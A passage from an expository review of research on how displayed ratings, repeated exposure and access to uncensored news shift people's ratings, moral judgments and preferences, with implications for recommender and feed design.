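Here *N* is the number of films in the catalogue, *r* is a rating the user gave, and *p* is the chance that she would rate that film. Comedies have a *p* of 0.5, so each rating counts twice. Westerns have a *p* of 0.05, so each rating counts 20 times. The estimate is (400 + 200)/200 = 3, which is correct.

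Reweighting does not correct pollution, because it changes how much each rating counts but not the rating itself. If a high number on the screen had raised each of her ratings by 0.3, the corrected average would be 3.3. A platform therefore needs a different remedy for each problem.

Pollution also slows the correction of mistakes. In 2003, the MovieLens researchers were concerned about people who flood a site with false ratings. Sites had relied on later viewers to rate the film more accurately and bring the average back. A simple model shows how anchoring delays this. Suppose each new viewer gives

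*r* = *m* + *k*(*A* − *m*)

where *m* is the rating she would give without a display, *A* is the average on the screen, and *k* is the strength of the pull. Say a film's first ten ratings are all false and one star too high. If *k* is 0, the error falls to 0.10 stars once 90 viewers have added their ratings. If *k* is 0.35, as in the joke experiment, the error is still about 0.23 stars at that point, and it takes about 340 viewers to bring it down to 0.10. The average does recover eventually, because each viewer follows the display only part of the way. It would not recover if the false ratings kept coming.

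### Why people move towards the number

Researchers have several explanations for why people's ratings move toward the number shown on screen. One is priming, in which the number might influence the experience itself. Someone who expects a 4.5-star comedy may watch in a better mood and laugh more, so the higher rating would accurately report greater enjoyment. If so, the number should matter more when people see it before the episode than after. The difference in ratings between the groups shown high and low numbers was 0.70 when they saw the number before the episode and 0.55 when they saw it after. Adomavicius and colleagues found no reliable effect of timing and conclude that people probably anchor on the number while forming their answer. But the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable priming effect, because the published standard deviations give the 0.15 gap between the two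 timings a standard error of about 0.33.

In the uncertainty account, the displayed rating affects how people choose their answer. A person who isn't sure how much she liked something has a range of plausible ratings in mind. She starts from the number on the screen and stops at the first rating in that range, so a high number leaves her near the top and a low one near the bottom. This explanation fits the MovieLens experiments, where people had to think back to old films. Adomavicius and colleagues find it less convincing for a joke that someone has just read.

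People who rate a joke immediately don't have to remember how funny they found it, but they may still not know whether it is worth 3 stars or 3.5. In these experiments, seeing a rating shifted people's average rating by about half a star or less compared with people who saw no number. That is roughly the imprecision one would expect when people turn an experience into stars.

People might also treat the system's prediction as evidence because they trust the system. The researchers tested this idea with the warning that the system was at an early stage. The warning reduced the difference between the high and low groups from 0.70 to 0.25, which they take as support for the role of trust. But they did not report a direct test of whether the warning weakened the prediction's effect on ratings. The reduction of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.35, based on their published figures, so it could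 be due to chance.

Trust can't explain all anchoring. In 1974, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune land on a number, then estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. People's estimates moved towards the wheel's number, even though they could see it was random. Unlike questions about taste, those questions had correct answers, so the results may not be a good guide to film ratings.

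In another study that Adomavicius and colleagues describe, people rated jokes while seeing a personalized prediction, an average of other users' ratings, or both. Each number alone had about the same influence on their ratings, and showing both had no more influence than showing one. If people were treating the numbers as evidence, two should have influenced them more than one, unless they thought both carried the same information.

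People may also copy a number more readily when they answer on the same scale. To test this, the group ran experiments in which people saw star ratings for digital songs and then named a price for them between 0 and 99 cents. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price people were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample of the song first, so the effect doesn't require a shared scale. Participants could buy the songs with real money, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. But a price is also a number people have to come up with on the spot, so the result doesn't show that they enjoyed the songs more.

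### Remedies

The press release on the MovieLens study advised designers to let people concentrate on rating while ignoring predictions. The simplest way would be to remove the prediction from the page where people rate, but that may not be enough. Viewers who saw a prediction before the comedy episode watched at least 20 minutes of television before rating it, and their ratings still moved towards the prediction.

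*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), another study by the group, tested seven ways of showing a predicted rating, and none removed the anchoring effect. Graphical displays produced less anchoring than equivalent numbers when people answered with a number of stars. Anchoring was stronger when the prediction and the answer had the same format, but it also occurred when the formats differed. Netflix has moved from stars to a "percent match" for predictions and thumbs up or down for answers, which might weaken anchoring because the two formats differ. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest testing such designs.

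Leaving out the number altogether was the best way to avoid bias. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) reports three laboratory experiments in which a list of recommended items without ratings produced no detectable bias in how people later rated the items. Adding numerical ratings to the list did produce bias, whether the recommendations were personalized or based on other users' average ratings. A service can therefore help people choose without showing them predicted ratings.

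Unlike in the earlier experiments, the researchers compared lists they labeled as top recommendations with lists they did not, because they could not realistically offer people a list of their worst matches. The label had little effect on ratings. The selection of items may still have an effect, because a list determines what people see, and the experiments on repeated exposure suggest that this can change what they like over time.

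Most feeds already resemble these lists, since they rank posts without showing a predicted rating, so anchoring on predictions should be a smaller problem for them than for film sites. But feeds often show how other people have responded, and in the joke study, averages of other people's ratings influenced participants about as much as predictions did. Adomavicius and colleagues do not settle whether written reviews and other social information have a similar effect.

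The remaining option is to correct ratings after people give them. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* proposes an algorithm that adjusts ratings known to be biased. In the joke experiment, for instance, if the researchers raise a prediction by 1.5 points and someone gives the joke 4 stars, they could subtract 0.35 × 1.5, or about 0.5, and record 3.5. This would be right on average but wrong for many individuals, because some people hardly respond to the prediction and others follow it closely.

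An ordinary site has a harder task, because it does not know how wrong its predictions are. A user who sees a predicted rating of 4.5 and gives the film 4.5 may have followed the number, or the prediction may have been right. The site could distinguish the two by hiding the prediction from a random sample of users and comparing their ratings with everyone else's. Adomavicius and colleagues also describe an approach that needs no experiment. It assumes that users conform to earlier ratings that are close to an item's quality and react against those that are far from it. Correcting for this made rating predictions somewhat more accurate, but the researchers note that the assumption still needs testing.

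### Whether the shift lasts

If the number changed people's taste and not just the rating they reported, its effect should remain when they rate the comedy again without seeing it. In 2022, Adomavicius and colleagues wrote that researchers had mostly studied immediate effects, and that it was unclear whether the bias lasts a day, a week or a month. In the comedy experiment, people gave their ratings 20 minutes after seeing the prediction, which shows only that the number can affect ratings when it is no longer on the screen.

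The best indirect evidence comes from viewers who saw the number after the episode. It could not have changed what they felt while watching, yet their ratings differed by 0.55 points, so it must have changed their answer or how they looked back on the episode. The effect was about as strong for viewers who saw the number first, so there is no clear sign that it also changed their enjoyment. On present evidence, anchoring seems mainly to change the ratings people report.

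A more informative test than a follow-up survey would be to let people choose, some weeks later and with no ratings on display, between another episode of the same show and a different programme. A survey would not fully settle the matter, because people may remember the rating they gave and repeat it to be consistent. If those who had seen a rating of 4.5 chose the show more often than those who had seen 1.5, the displayed rating would have affected more than their first answer.

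Even a one-minute shift can influence what a user sees later, because the site stores her rating and uses it to choose recommendations.

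## Moral judgments of headlines seen before

A survey can ask users what a feed ought to contain as well as what they like. In tests with news headlines, psychologists found that people condemn a familiar headline, or the wrongdoing it describes, slightly less than a new one. They call this the moral repetition effect. People can give reasons for a moral judgment, so one might expect repetition to change it less than it changes a liking for melodies or polygons.

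### Fake headlines with a warning

Effron and Raj (2020), in *Misinformation and Morality*, took 12 fake headlines about American politics, with their photographs, from a fact-checking website. Half would appeal to Republicans and half to Democrats. Each participant first saw six of the headlines, chosen at random, and rated qualities such as how funny or interesting they were. After some unrelated questions, the participant saw all 12 and rated how unethical and how acceptable it would be to publish each one. The researchers reversed the acceptability rating and averaged it with the unethicality rating to get a moral condemnation score from 0 to 100.

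Just before these ratings, the researchers told everyone that fact-checkers had confirmed all the headlines were false. They wanted to rule out the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more if one has encountered it before. Someone who thinks a familiar headline is true will object less to its publication.

In Experiment 1, 138 people each saw six headlines four times before rating them alongside new ones. They gave the familiar headlines an average score of 66.4 and the new ones 70.4, a standardised effect size of about 0.26. They rated the familiar headlines as no more accurate than the new ones, and mistook a headline for a true one only about 6% of the time. They were also slightly more willing to "like" or share a familiar headline, and slightly less willing to block an acquaintance who posted it, but these differences were under 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

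Even one earlier view had an effect, though a smaller one. In Experiment 2, 796 people rated headlines they had seen once 75.7 on average and new ones 77.1, an effect size of about 0.15. Each person rated both kinds of headline, so the researchers calculated these effect sizes by dividing the average difference by how much that difference varied between people. The usual *d*, which is used elsewhere, would be smaller because the ratings themselves vary more.

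Effron and Raj left warnings out of Experiment 4 because people on social media rarely get one before every false headline. They asked 296 people how unethical it would be to share each headline. The average rating was 52.8 for headlines seen four times and 57.4 for new ones. Participants then had to choose four of the 12 headlines to pass on to people in a later study. On average, they chose 2.25 familiar headlines and 1.75 new ones, while choosing at random would give two of each. Repetition therefore affected which headlines people chose to share as well as how they rated them, although they had to choose four and were not posting under their own names.

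### Instinct and deliberation

Effron and Raj suspected that a familiar headline feels true even to someone who knows it is false, and that this feeling makes publishing it seem less bad. If so, people who reason about their answers should show less of the effect. They tested this in Experiment 3 with 761 people, who again saw six headlines four times each and then learned that all the headlines were fake.

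The researchers then randomly divided the participants into two groups. They told one group to answer quickly, go by their first instinct and pay attention to their feelings. They told the other group to take their time, ignore gut feelings and think very hard about whether publishing the headline would be ethical. People in the second group also had to type two reasons before rating each headline.

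| Instruction | Seen four times | New | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by instinct | 65.4 | 68.2 | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| Deliberate and type two reasons | 70.1 | 71.6 | 1.4 | 0.11 |

Repetition had about half as large an effect on the people who deliberated (1.4 points) as on the other group (2.8 points). The researchers estimated the difference at 1.39 points, with a standard error of 0.88 and a *p*-value of .057. This is just above the usual threshold of .05, so the study did not reliably show that deliberation weakens the effect.

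That *p*-value comes from a one-tailed test, which Effron and Raj chose in advance because they predicted the direction of the result. A two-tailed test would give about .11. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.1 points, so deliberation may have made no difference or may have removed nearly all of the effect.

A second analysis, also planned in advance, left out the 5.5% of ratings given to headlines that people later misidentified as true. The difference between the groups rose to 1.92 points (*p* = .016), and repetition no longer had a reliable effect on the people who deliberated. This is some support for the idea that deliberation protects people. But participants sorted the headlines into true and false after rating them, so both the earlier exposure and the instructions could have influenced which ratings were excluded. Effron and Raj concluded that they did not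 have enough evidence to say that deliberation weakens the effect.

The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. The researchers calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.92 points. They would have needed nearly twice as many people to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 1.39 points.

There was also no third group without instructions, so it is unclear whether deliberating would weaken the effect of repetition or concentrating on one's feelings would strengthen it. The results of Experiment 1 tentatively suggest the first, because participants there got neither instruction and showed an effect at least as large as the instinct group's. People probably answer such questions by instinct unless asked to do otherwise.

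Deliberation had a clearer effect on the overall level of condemnation. People who deliberated gave scores about four points higher than the instinct group, a larger difference than repetition made in either group. They condemned even familiar headlines more (70.1) than the instinct group condemned new ones (68.2). So if a platform replaced a quick question with a reflective one, the change of question could move scores more than any reduction in the effect of exposure. The experiment does not show which level better represents people's views. Typing reasons may have brought out objections people already had, or led them to think of new ones.

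*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, who judged business scandals, everyday misdeeds and other wrongdoing less harshly when they had read about them before. When Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion, the effect disappeared.

These experiments make it likely that reflecting while answering gives some protection. They don't show how much protection it would give in an ordinary survey, since few users would type two reasons for every post. There is also no evidence that reflective people are protected without prompting. Participants in Experiment 3 took a three-question test of how readily they override a wrong first answer, and their scores did not reliably predict how much repetition affected them.

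### Two weeks of text messages

In the laboratory experiments, people gave their ratings only minutes after the repeated views. In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) texted people five headlines a day for 15 days of their ordinary lives, one every two hours from late morning. Participants earned a few cents for each reply saying how interesting the headline was. On the 16th day, 607 people completed a survey about eight false headlines they had received and eight they had not.

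The headlines described corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby or headphones exploding in a man's ear. Participants rated how unethical the behaviour was, not how unethical it would be to publish the headline, so the study does not measure what they thought belonged in a feed.

Participants rated the familiar wrongdoings 79.4 on average and the new ones 80.9, an effect size of 0.12. This is about half the effect in laboratory experiments with similar headlines, but it persisted despite distractions and a delay of at least a day since the last text message. Participants guessing the study's purpose can't explain much of the effect. When asked what the study was about, only three mentioned a link between exposure and moral judgment, and another 14 mentioned fading feelings.

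The researchers also varied how often people saw each headline. Counting the final survey as one view, people saw the new headlines once and the others 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The ratings fitted a logarithmic curve:

*U* = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(*n*)

Here *U* is the average rating of how unethical the behaviour is, and *n* is the number of views. Each doubling of *n* lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, so the curve falls from 80.8 at one view to 79.7 at four and 78.6 at 16. Zajonc found the same shape for liking. In an earlier laboratory experiment, Effron found no further change between the second and sixth views. The text-message curve implies a drop of only about 0.9 points over that range, which an experiment could easily miss.

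### Replications and accuracy prompts

Effron took part in all the experiments described so far, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, ran a registered replication, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data. They used a larger and more recent set of false headlines and again found that repetition clearly reduced moral condemnation.

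Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *True and Moral by Repetition*, found a similar effect with positive stereotypes, which were neither news nor obviously wrong. They showed 180 Americans statements such as "Italians are family-oriented" for two seconds each. Half the participants later rated how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group, giving an average of 42.1 to stereotypes they had just seen and 44.2 to the others. The remaining participants rated how true the stereotypes were, giving an average of 65.6 to the familiar ones and 63.2 to the others.

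Orchinik and colleagues also tested whether asking people about a headline's accuracy, a milder form of reflection than typing reasons, changes how much repetition softens their judgment. It might, because people who are not thinking about whether a headline is true may feel less outrage at it. The researchers found insufficient evidence that the question made a difference. It may have no effect, or one too small for the experiment to detect.

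There was reason to expect such prompts to work, because they reduce the effect of repetition on belief. Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, had 403 people first rate political headlines for either interest or truthfulness. Later, everyone rated the accuracy of these and new headlines from 1 to 4. Among those who had first rated interest, false headlines averaged 2.28 if they had been seen before and 2.07 if they were new. Among those who had first rated truthfulness, the averages were 2.18 and 2.17.

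The timing of the judgment may matter. In Calvillo and Smelter's experiment, people thought about accuracy when they first saw the headline, before it had become familiar. Users answer a survey after the feed has shown them similar posts, perhaps many times. A platform could ask for a judgment at first sight, but nobody has shown that this would protect later moral judgments as it protects beliefs.

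### Truth, anger and infamy

One explanation is that repetition makes a headline seem truer, so publishing it seems less wrong. Psychologists have studied this illusory truth effect since Hasher and colleagues found that people rated repeated trivia statements as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. According to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, later researchers have also found it with rumours, opinions, product claims and health information. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

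The effect extends even to claims that few people believe. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, found that seeing a fake headline once made people rate it as more accurate, both in the same session and a week later. This happened even with headlines labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. Repetition did not make plainly absurd statements, such as "The earth is a perfect square", seem more accurate.

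Belief can't explain the results of Experiment 1, because Effron and Raj reminded people that the headlines were false and found no difference in accuracy ratings. They suggest that a familiar headline could still feel true to someone who knows it is false. This is hard to test, because if people disregard that feeling when they rate accuracy, their ratings won't reflect it.

The text-message study is a bigger problem for this explanation. If a headline seems truer, publishing it should seem more acceptable, but a company's cruelty to animals should not seem less wrong because it really happened. If anything, people should be angrier about it. Yet Pillai and colleagues found that repetition raised truth ratings from 47.3 to 51.1 out of 100 and lowered condemnation. They speculate that people excuse wrongdoing they think is real so that they can keep believing the world is fair. In their analysis,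 however, the increase in perceived truth explained less than a tenth of a point of the drop in condemnation.

Habituation is a better explanation because it can account for both sets of results. It makes a listener tire of a song, and it would make a user less upset by a scandal. The first report of a wrongdoing makes people angry, but later reports anger them less, and they judge less harshly when they are less angry. In the text-message study, people's anger was about two points lower for familiar wrongdoings. Condemnation fell by 1.4 points, and the lower anger accounted for roughly 1.0 of those. Another quarter of a point was associated with people finding the behaviour less unusual.

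These calculations rest on correlations between ratings from the same survey, so people may report less anger because they have already decided that a deed is not so bad. Effron's instruction to judge by reason provides better evidence, because it changed the role of emotion and the effect disappeared.

A general rise in liking, as in the mere exposure experiments, may also contribute. In Experiment 4, people liked the familiar fake headlines slightly more, believed them more and thought more people had seen them. When Effron and Raj adjusted for all three, the difference in condemnation fell by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.0 points, though they emphasise that an effect remained. Without a warning, several effects of repetition probably combine to reduce condemnation.

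Repetition can also increase condemnation, because people who hear about a scandal from several sources may infer that it is infamous, as Brady and Effron (2025) point out in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*. In their experiments, repeated reports from different sources still lowered condemnation overall. But when the researchers highlighted more than a million negative reactions to each repeated scandal, repetition no longer lowered condemnation, although people's feelings still faded. In a feed that shows how many people are outraged, the effects of fading feelings and perceived infamy on condemnation may cancel out.

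The paper's online supplement describes two further experiments with the same corporate wrongdoings. In one, 1,003 British participants saw headlines about each wrongdoing from different news outlets, and rated the familiar wrongdoings 68.7 on average and the new ones 70.5. In the other, 807 participants saw the same headline apparently posted by different social media users, and the averages were 72.6 for familiar wrongdoings and 75.7 for new ones. The effect therefore does not depend on seeing the same post from the same source. The researchers also left questions about anger out of both experiments, in case those questions had drawn attention to people's feelings, and the effect still appeared.

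In the second of these experiments, the researchers asked some people to imagine that their ratings would appear on social media, expecting this to weaken the effect. Instead, the effect was 3.9 points in this group and 2.3 points among people whose answers stayed confidential, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. There is no sign that making survey answers public would reduce the effect.

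### What a few points do to a ranking

A shift of one to four points on a 100-point scale barely changes one person's answer. Repetition did not make people approve of slapping a baby. The effects in the supplement's two experiments are only about 0.06 and 0.10 by the usual definition of *d*.

A ranking system, however, averages many answers, which removes random variation but leaves a shared shift in place. If *n* people who have all seen a headline before each rate it once, the average is roughly

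average = *m* − *s* ± *σ*/√*n*

Here *m* is the average rating people would have given at first sight, *s* is the shift from repetition, and *σ*/√*n* is the standard error. In the first supplementary experiment, *s* was 1.87 and ratings of the same headline had a standard deviation of about 29. The standard error would be 2.9 points with 100 answers, which is large enough to hide the shift. With 10,000 answers it would fall to 0.3 points, a sixth of the shift, and the platform's estimate would be very precise but still slightly wrong.

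Whether this changes the order of posts depends on how far apart their scores are. The standard deviation between headlines was about 16 points in that experiment and 11 in the text-message study. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with that spread, a two-point shift would reverse the order of about 4% or 5% of pairs of one familiar and one new headline, and a four-point shift would reverse 7% to 10%. All these headlines described wrongdoing, and a feed contains a much wider range of posts, so repetition would reverse fewer pairs there. It would matter most for posts with similar scores or scores near a cutoff. For example, if a platform demoted everything with a score above 70, the average headline in Experiment 1 would be demoted when it was new but not when it was familiar.

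Feeds show some posts far more often than others, so the posts that gain from repetition are the ones that have already spread widely. If users had seen every post equally often, all the scores would fall together and the order would stay the same. The gain could lead the platform to show widely seen posts even more, but the logarithmic curve limits this loop, because going from 16 views to 32 lowers condemnation by only about another half a point.

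The experiments may also miss part of a feed's effect. They compare familiar and new headlines that the same person rated in the same survey, so they can't detect a change that affects all headlines alike. After receiving headlines about corporate scandals by text message for two weeks, participants may have become more lenient about corporate wrongdoing in general, including wrongdoing they had not read about. Pillai and colleagues had no comparison group without such headlines, so the 1.4-point difference they found could understate the total effect.

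To limit the shift, a platform could ask moral questions only of users who have not yet seen the post. It could also record how often each respondent has seen the post and adjust the score using a curve like the one from the text-message study. Either method would account for repeated views of a single post but not for increased leniency towards a whole category. The adjustment would also be inaccurate for some people. Pillai and colleagues estimated that the effect of repetition averaged 1.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between people, which implies that roughly one person in five became slightly harsher.

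Both methods treat the first reaction as the correct one, which is debatable. A user who has calmed down may judge a scandal more fairly than one who has just read about it. This argument for trusting later judgments is weaker for the fake headlines, because people who already knew a story was false had little to learn from seeing it four times.

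## Beijing students given access to foreign news

Repetition changed judgments of headlines by only a few points, but a field experiment in China produced much larger changes over 18 months. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and paid some of them small sums to look at a foreign newspaper. Most of the students had never been able to read such news freely.

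### The groups and the records

In November 2015, 1,807 students at two universities completed a first survey. Of these, 331 already used software to get around the government's blocks on foreign websites, and Chen and Yang followed them for comparison. They randomly divided the other 1,476 students into four groups.

| Group | Students | Free access for 18 months | Encouragement for four months |
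|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

Access meant a subscription to a fast, reliable tool that normally cost $25 a month. For the first two months, the researchers encouraged students with newsletters that introduced blocked websites and showed how differently foreign and Chinese outlets reported the same events. Over the next two months, they sent students four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers students could find through the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. The encouragement-only group received the same material without the tool, so the researchers could check whether encouragement alone changed students' responses.

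The tool's server recorded visits by students who had activated it to foreign websites, but not to Chinese ones. Students answered further surveys after six and 18 months. The free subscription ended just before the last survey, in which the researchers offered everyone the tool for about $4.50 a month and recorded who bought it.

### Reading before and after the quizzes

Only 55% of the access-only students activated the tool. By comparison, 86% of students who won a video-streaming subscription, which the researchers gave away as a decoy, activated it within a week, so the access-only students had not simply overlooked the offer. Active users in this group spent their time on Google, YouTube and entertainment. Fewer than 5% of them read foreign news regularly, and there was no sign of growing interest in later months.

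The newsletters made little difference to what students read either. Encouraged students started to read the *New York Times* only when the quizzes began, for an average of 5.6 minutes a week among those who had activated the tool. They kept reading it after the last quiz, in March 2016. The table shows average daily use from then until April 2017, counting students who never activated the tool as zero.

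| Minutes a day | Access only | Access and encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| All foreign websites | 31.5 | 31.9 |
| Entertainment sites | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| *New York Times* | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Wikipedia | 0.05 | 0.54 |

Encouraged students read the newspaper for about four minutes a week, compared with half a minute in the access-only group. Four minutes is not much, but the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9. Total time on foreign sites was almost the same in both groups, so the quizzes changed what students read but not how long they spent on these sites.

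The encouraged students also came to value access more. To measure this, Chen and Yang had students choose between a month of access and various sums of cash, and carried out some of the choices to give students a reason to answer honestly. The amount that encouraged students would pay rose by $1.05 a month, or 34%. They also came to trust foreign outlets more and Chinese ones less. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of them paid to renew it, while fewer than 1% of the control group bought one. Including those who planned to buy a different tool, 52% of encouraged students were likely to keep their access.

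These purchases don't measure demand for news alone. Nearly 21% of the access-only students also intended to renew, although they read almost no foreign news. They probably wanted Google, social media and entertainment. The offer cost less than a fifth of the normal price, so the 23% might not have bought at full price.

### Low demand before, higher demand after

A survey in November 2015 would have found that these students had little interest in foreign news. The access-only group behaved consistently with that, hardly reading foreign news in the 18 months they had access to it. But in the encouraged group, both stated interest and reading behaviour changed after quizzes worth at most $10 per student. Even when what people say they want matches what they click, both can still change with wider exposure.

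The students gave both survey answers after repeated exposure, the first after years of using a censored internet and the second after months of reading a newspaper that the researchers had picked. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang suggests that growing up with a blocked internet may have kept demand low. Fewer than 1% of the students were unaware of censorship, but they could know that material was blocked without knowing how much they would value it.

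Chen and Yang explain how low demand can sustain itself by comparing the student to a gambler who must choose between a machine with a known payout and one with an unknown payout. In simplified form, she judges foreign news by

*V* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*l* − *c*

Here *q* is the chance she gives to finding an important story that Chinese media left out, *h* is the value of reading foreign news when there is such a story, *l* is its value when there isn't, and *c* is the cost of access. Suppose Chinese news is worth 5 to her, *h* is 10, *l* is 2 and access is free. If *q* is 0.2, she expects foreign news to be worth only 3.6, so she ignores it. If the true chance is 0.5, foreign news is actually worth 6, but she can't discover this without reading it. In the full model, she also considers what she might learn by trying foreign news, but she still never tries it if *q* is low enough.

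Free access removes *c*, but this does not help if the student underestimates *q*. The quizzes gave her a reason to look anyway. A feed could create the same problem by rarely showing a user documentaries because she once said she didn't care for them. She would keep giving the same answer because she would have little new experience to base it on.

### Did students learn, or did their tastes change?

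The results could mean that students had always wanted informative news and had misjudged where to find it. Or the experience may have changed what they wanted, by making them more interested in politics, giving them a new habit or altering their political views.

If the students learned more but their tastes stayed the same, their later answer is the better guide to what they want because they had better information when they gave it. A student could call her first answer a mistake by the standards she held at the time. If her tastes changed, the two answers reflect different wishes, and the later one doesn't deserve more weight just because it came second.

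The surveys asked students to rate, from 0 to 10, how much extra information they would get from a foreign report after reading a Chinese one. Encouraged students raised this estimate, while the control group continued to think foreign outlets added little. In the last survey, encouraged students also correctly answered about 0.9 more of the seven questions on recent censored events, although the newsletters and quizzes had not covered those events. They did no better on events that Chinese media had reported, so the extra knowledge they gained was the kind that made foreign news worth reading.

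The students also read more when there was more to learn. Their time on the *New York Times* was 157% above their average in the week the Panama Papers appeared, and 180% above it when Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president. Habit alone would produce steadier reading. However, the share of students who visited regularly changed much less from week to week, as one would expect if they had formed a habit of checking the site.

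Students who knew least at the start changed most, as did those from poorer families, who may have had fewer other sources of uncensored news. This also suggests learning, though Chen and Yang advise caution because they compared many subgroups. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, provide further support from people who already knew the value of what they were missing. They argue that blocking a favourite service gives its users a stronger motive to learn to evade censorship. After China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users learned to get around the block and then visited other blocked sites for the first time.

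Other measurements suggest that the students' tastes changed. After six months, encouraged students were more interested in politics and more accepting of same-sex marriage and abortion. By the end, they also considered it more important to live in a democracy. Learning that a newspaper is informative would not by itself have these effects.

The fall in their opinion of the government is harder to classify. A student might lower her rating because she had learned about corruption, or because she had started to care more about it. At the end of the experiment, their trust in the central government was about 1.6 points lower than unexposed students' on a scale from 0 to 10, and their satisfaction with its economic and political performance was about 1.3 points lower.

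In the six-month survey, students divided 100 points among eight criteria for judging a government, including prosperity, free speech and the rule of law. The encouraged students were already less satisfied with the government's performance than the others, but their priorities did not differ reliably. This suggests that they mainly changed their beliefs about the government, not their standards for judging it. Their standards may also have changed somewhat, since they were more interested in democracy at the end of the study.

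Habit could explain the continued reading without any learning or change in political values. *Staying Tuned for Censored Information Sources?* (Qin, 2023) uses diaries and interviews to study why mainland Chinese students in Hong Kong keep using censored sources when they have alternatives, and treats media habits as part of the answer. Habit could presumably also keep people using a new source.

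Chen and Yang tested one version of this idea by telling half of the encouraged students that their access would expire after 18 months. People who expect a habit to become expensive should avoid forming it, but these students used the tool just as much as the others. The researchers call this a weak test because students who never planned to pay faced no future cost. They accept that their experiment can't separate learning from habit, although habit alone would not necessarily raise students' opinion of foreign outlets.

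The newsletters' failure is a problem for the learning account, because a good description should have raised demand at once if students lacked only information. But students may have had little reason to believe a newsletter's claim that a site was informative. They may have needed to read a newspaper for some time before they could judge it, much as people need to taste a food. The newsletters may also have made the quizzes more effective, because every encouraged student received the newsletters first.

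Learning is a better explanation than a change in taste for why students came to value foreign news more, because their beliefs about the outlets and their knowledge of censored events changed together. Taste and habit probably contributed as well. Offering the subscription again several months after it expired would have been a more decisive test, because a habit should weaken during the break, while students who had learned that the newspaper was useful should still want it.

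### Whether the later beliefs were accurate

The argument for trusting the students' later answer also depends on whether they learned something true. Chen and Yang acknowledge that exposure may have given students too high an opinion of foreign media. The researchers paid students a bonus for accurate economic forecasts, and those forecasts provide a partial check.

After six months, encouraged students predicted that China's economy would grow by 6.3% in 2016, while unexposed students predicted about 7.6%. Actual growth was 6.7%, so the encouraged students were closer. At the end of the experiment, they expected the Shanghai stock index to finish 2017 at 3,046, while the others expected about 3,364. It finished at 3,307, so the encouraged students were further off. They also overestimated growth in the United States by more than the others did. Stock prices are hard to predict, so the index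 forecast is weak evidence of general knowledge, but the results don't show that exposure made students' beliefs more accurate in every area.

Encouraged students also did not start visiting other foreign news sites regularly. Chen and Yang suggest that a second newspaper adds little for someone who already reads one. If so, quizzes about a different newspaper might have led students to value that one instead. Their later answers are better evidence that they had undervalued foreign news than that they had found the outlet that suited them best.

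### Differences from an ordinary feed

Most participants attended one of China's most selective universities. They may have been more curious than other citizens, but they also knew more about politics at the start and had less to learn. The experiment randomized only students who did not already use a tool to get around internet censorship, which excluded many who had already discovered that they wanted one. About 24% of participants dropped out before the last survey, at similar rates across the groups.

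Students might also have hidden their political views. To check this at the start, the researchers had half of them report only how many statements in a list they agreed with, not which ones. From these totals, they estimated that 69.7% did not completely trust the central government. When asked directly, 68.9% of the other half said they did not. Fear therefore seems to have had little effect on answers to that question. The encouragement alone also cannot explain the change in beliefs about the media, because students who received it without access answered those questions much like the control group.

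The students could misjudge what they were missing more easily than most people, because the government had blocked an entire class of reporting. On most platforms, users have seen at least a few examples of the content they say they don't want. If their answers change after months of heavier exposure, the change is less likely to come from discovering something new, so there is less reason to prefer their later answers.

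The quizzes also required attention. To earn the money, students typically had to find an article, answer a question about it, name its author and identify another article by the same person. No group saw foreign news in a feed, among other posts they could scroll past, so the experiment can't show whether that kind of exposure would have had the same effect without a reason to read closely.

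## Valuing Facebook after a month without it, and what regret reports measure

The Beijing students came to value foreign news more after reading it for a while. Researchers can also study exposure by taking away something people already use every day. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to stay off Facebook for four weeks and measured the change in their valuation of it, the amount of money they would require to give it up. Regret reports, in which people say they wish they had not watched something or had stopped sooner, are a narrower kind of judgment, and the evidence on what changes them is weaker.

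### Putting a price on four weeks

The researchers recruited people in autumn 2018 through Facebook advertisements that did not mention the study's topic. On 11 October, they asked participants for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, until just after the midterm elections. A computer had already drawn an offer for each participant. Participants whose offer was higher than their figure had to deactivate and would be paid the full offer. If the offer was lower, they kept their accounts and got nothing.

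This procedure gives people a reason to answer honestly. Suppose four weeks of Facebook are worth $80 to someone. If she asks for $120 and the offer is $102, she misses a deal that would have left her $22 better off. If she asks for $50 and the offer is $60, she gives up something worth $80 for $60. The amount she asks for affects only whether the deal goes ahead, not how much she receives, so she can't gain by misstating it. The researchers also had everyone deactivate for 24 hours regardless of the offer, so that people wouldn't include the nuisance of deactivating in their price.

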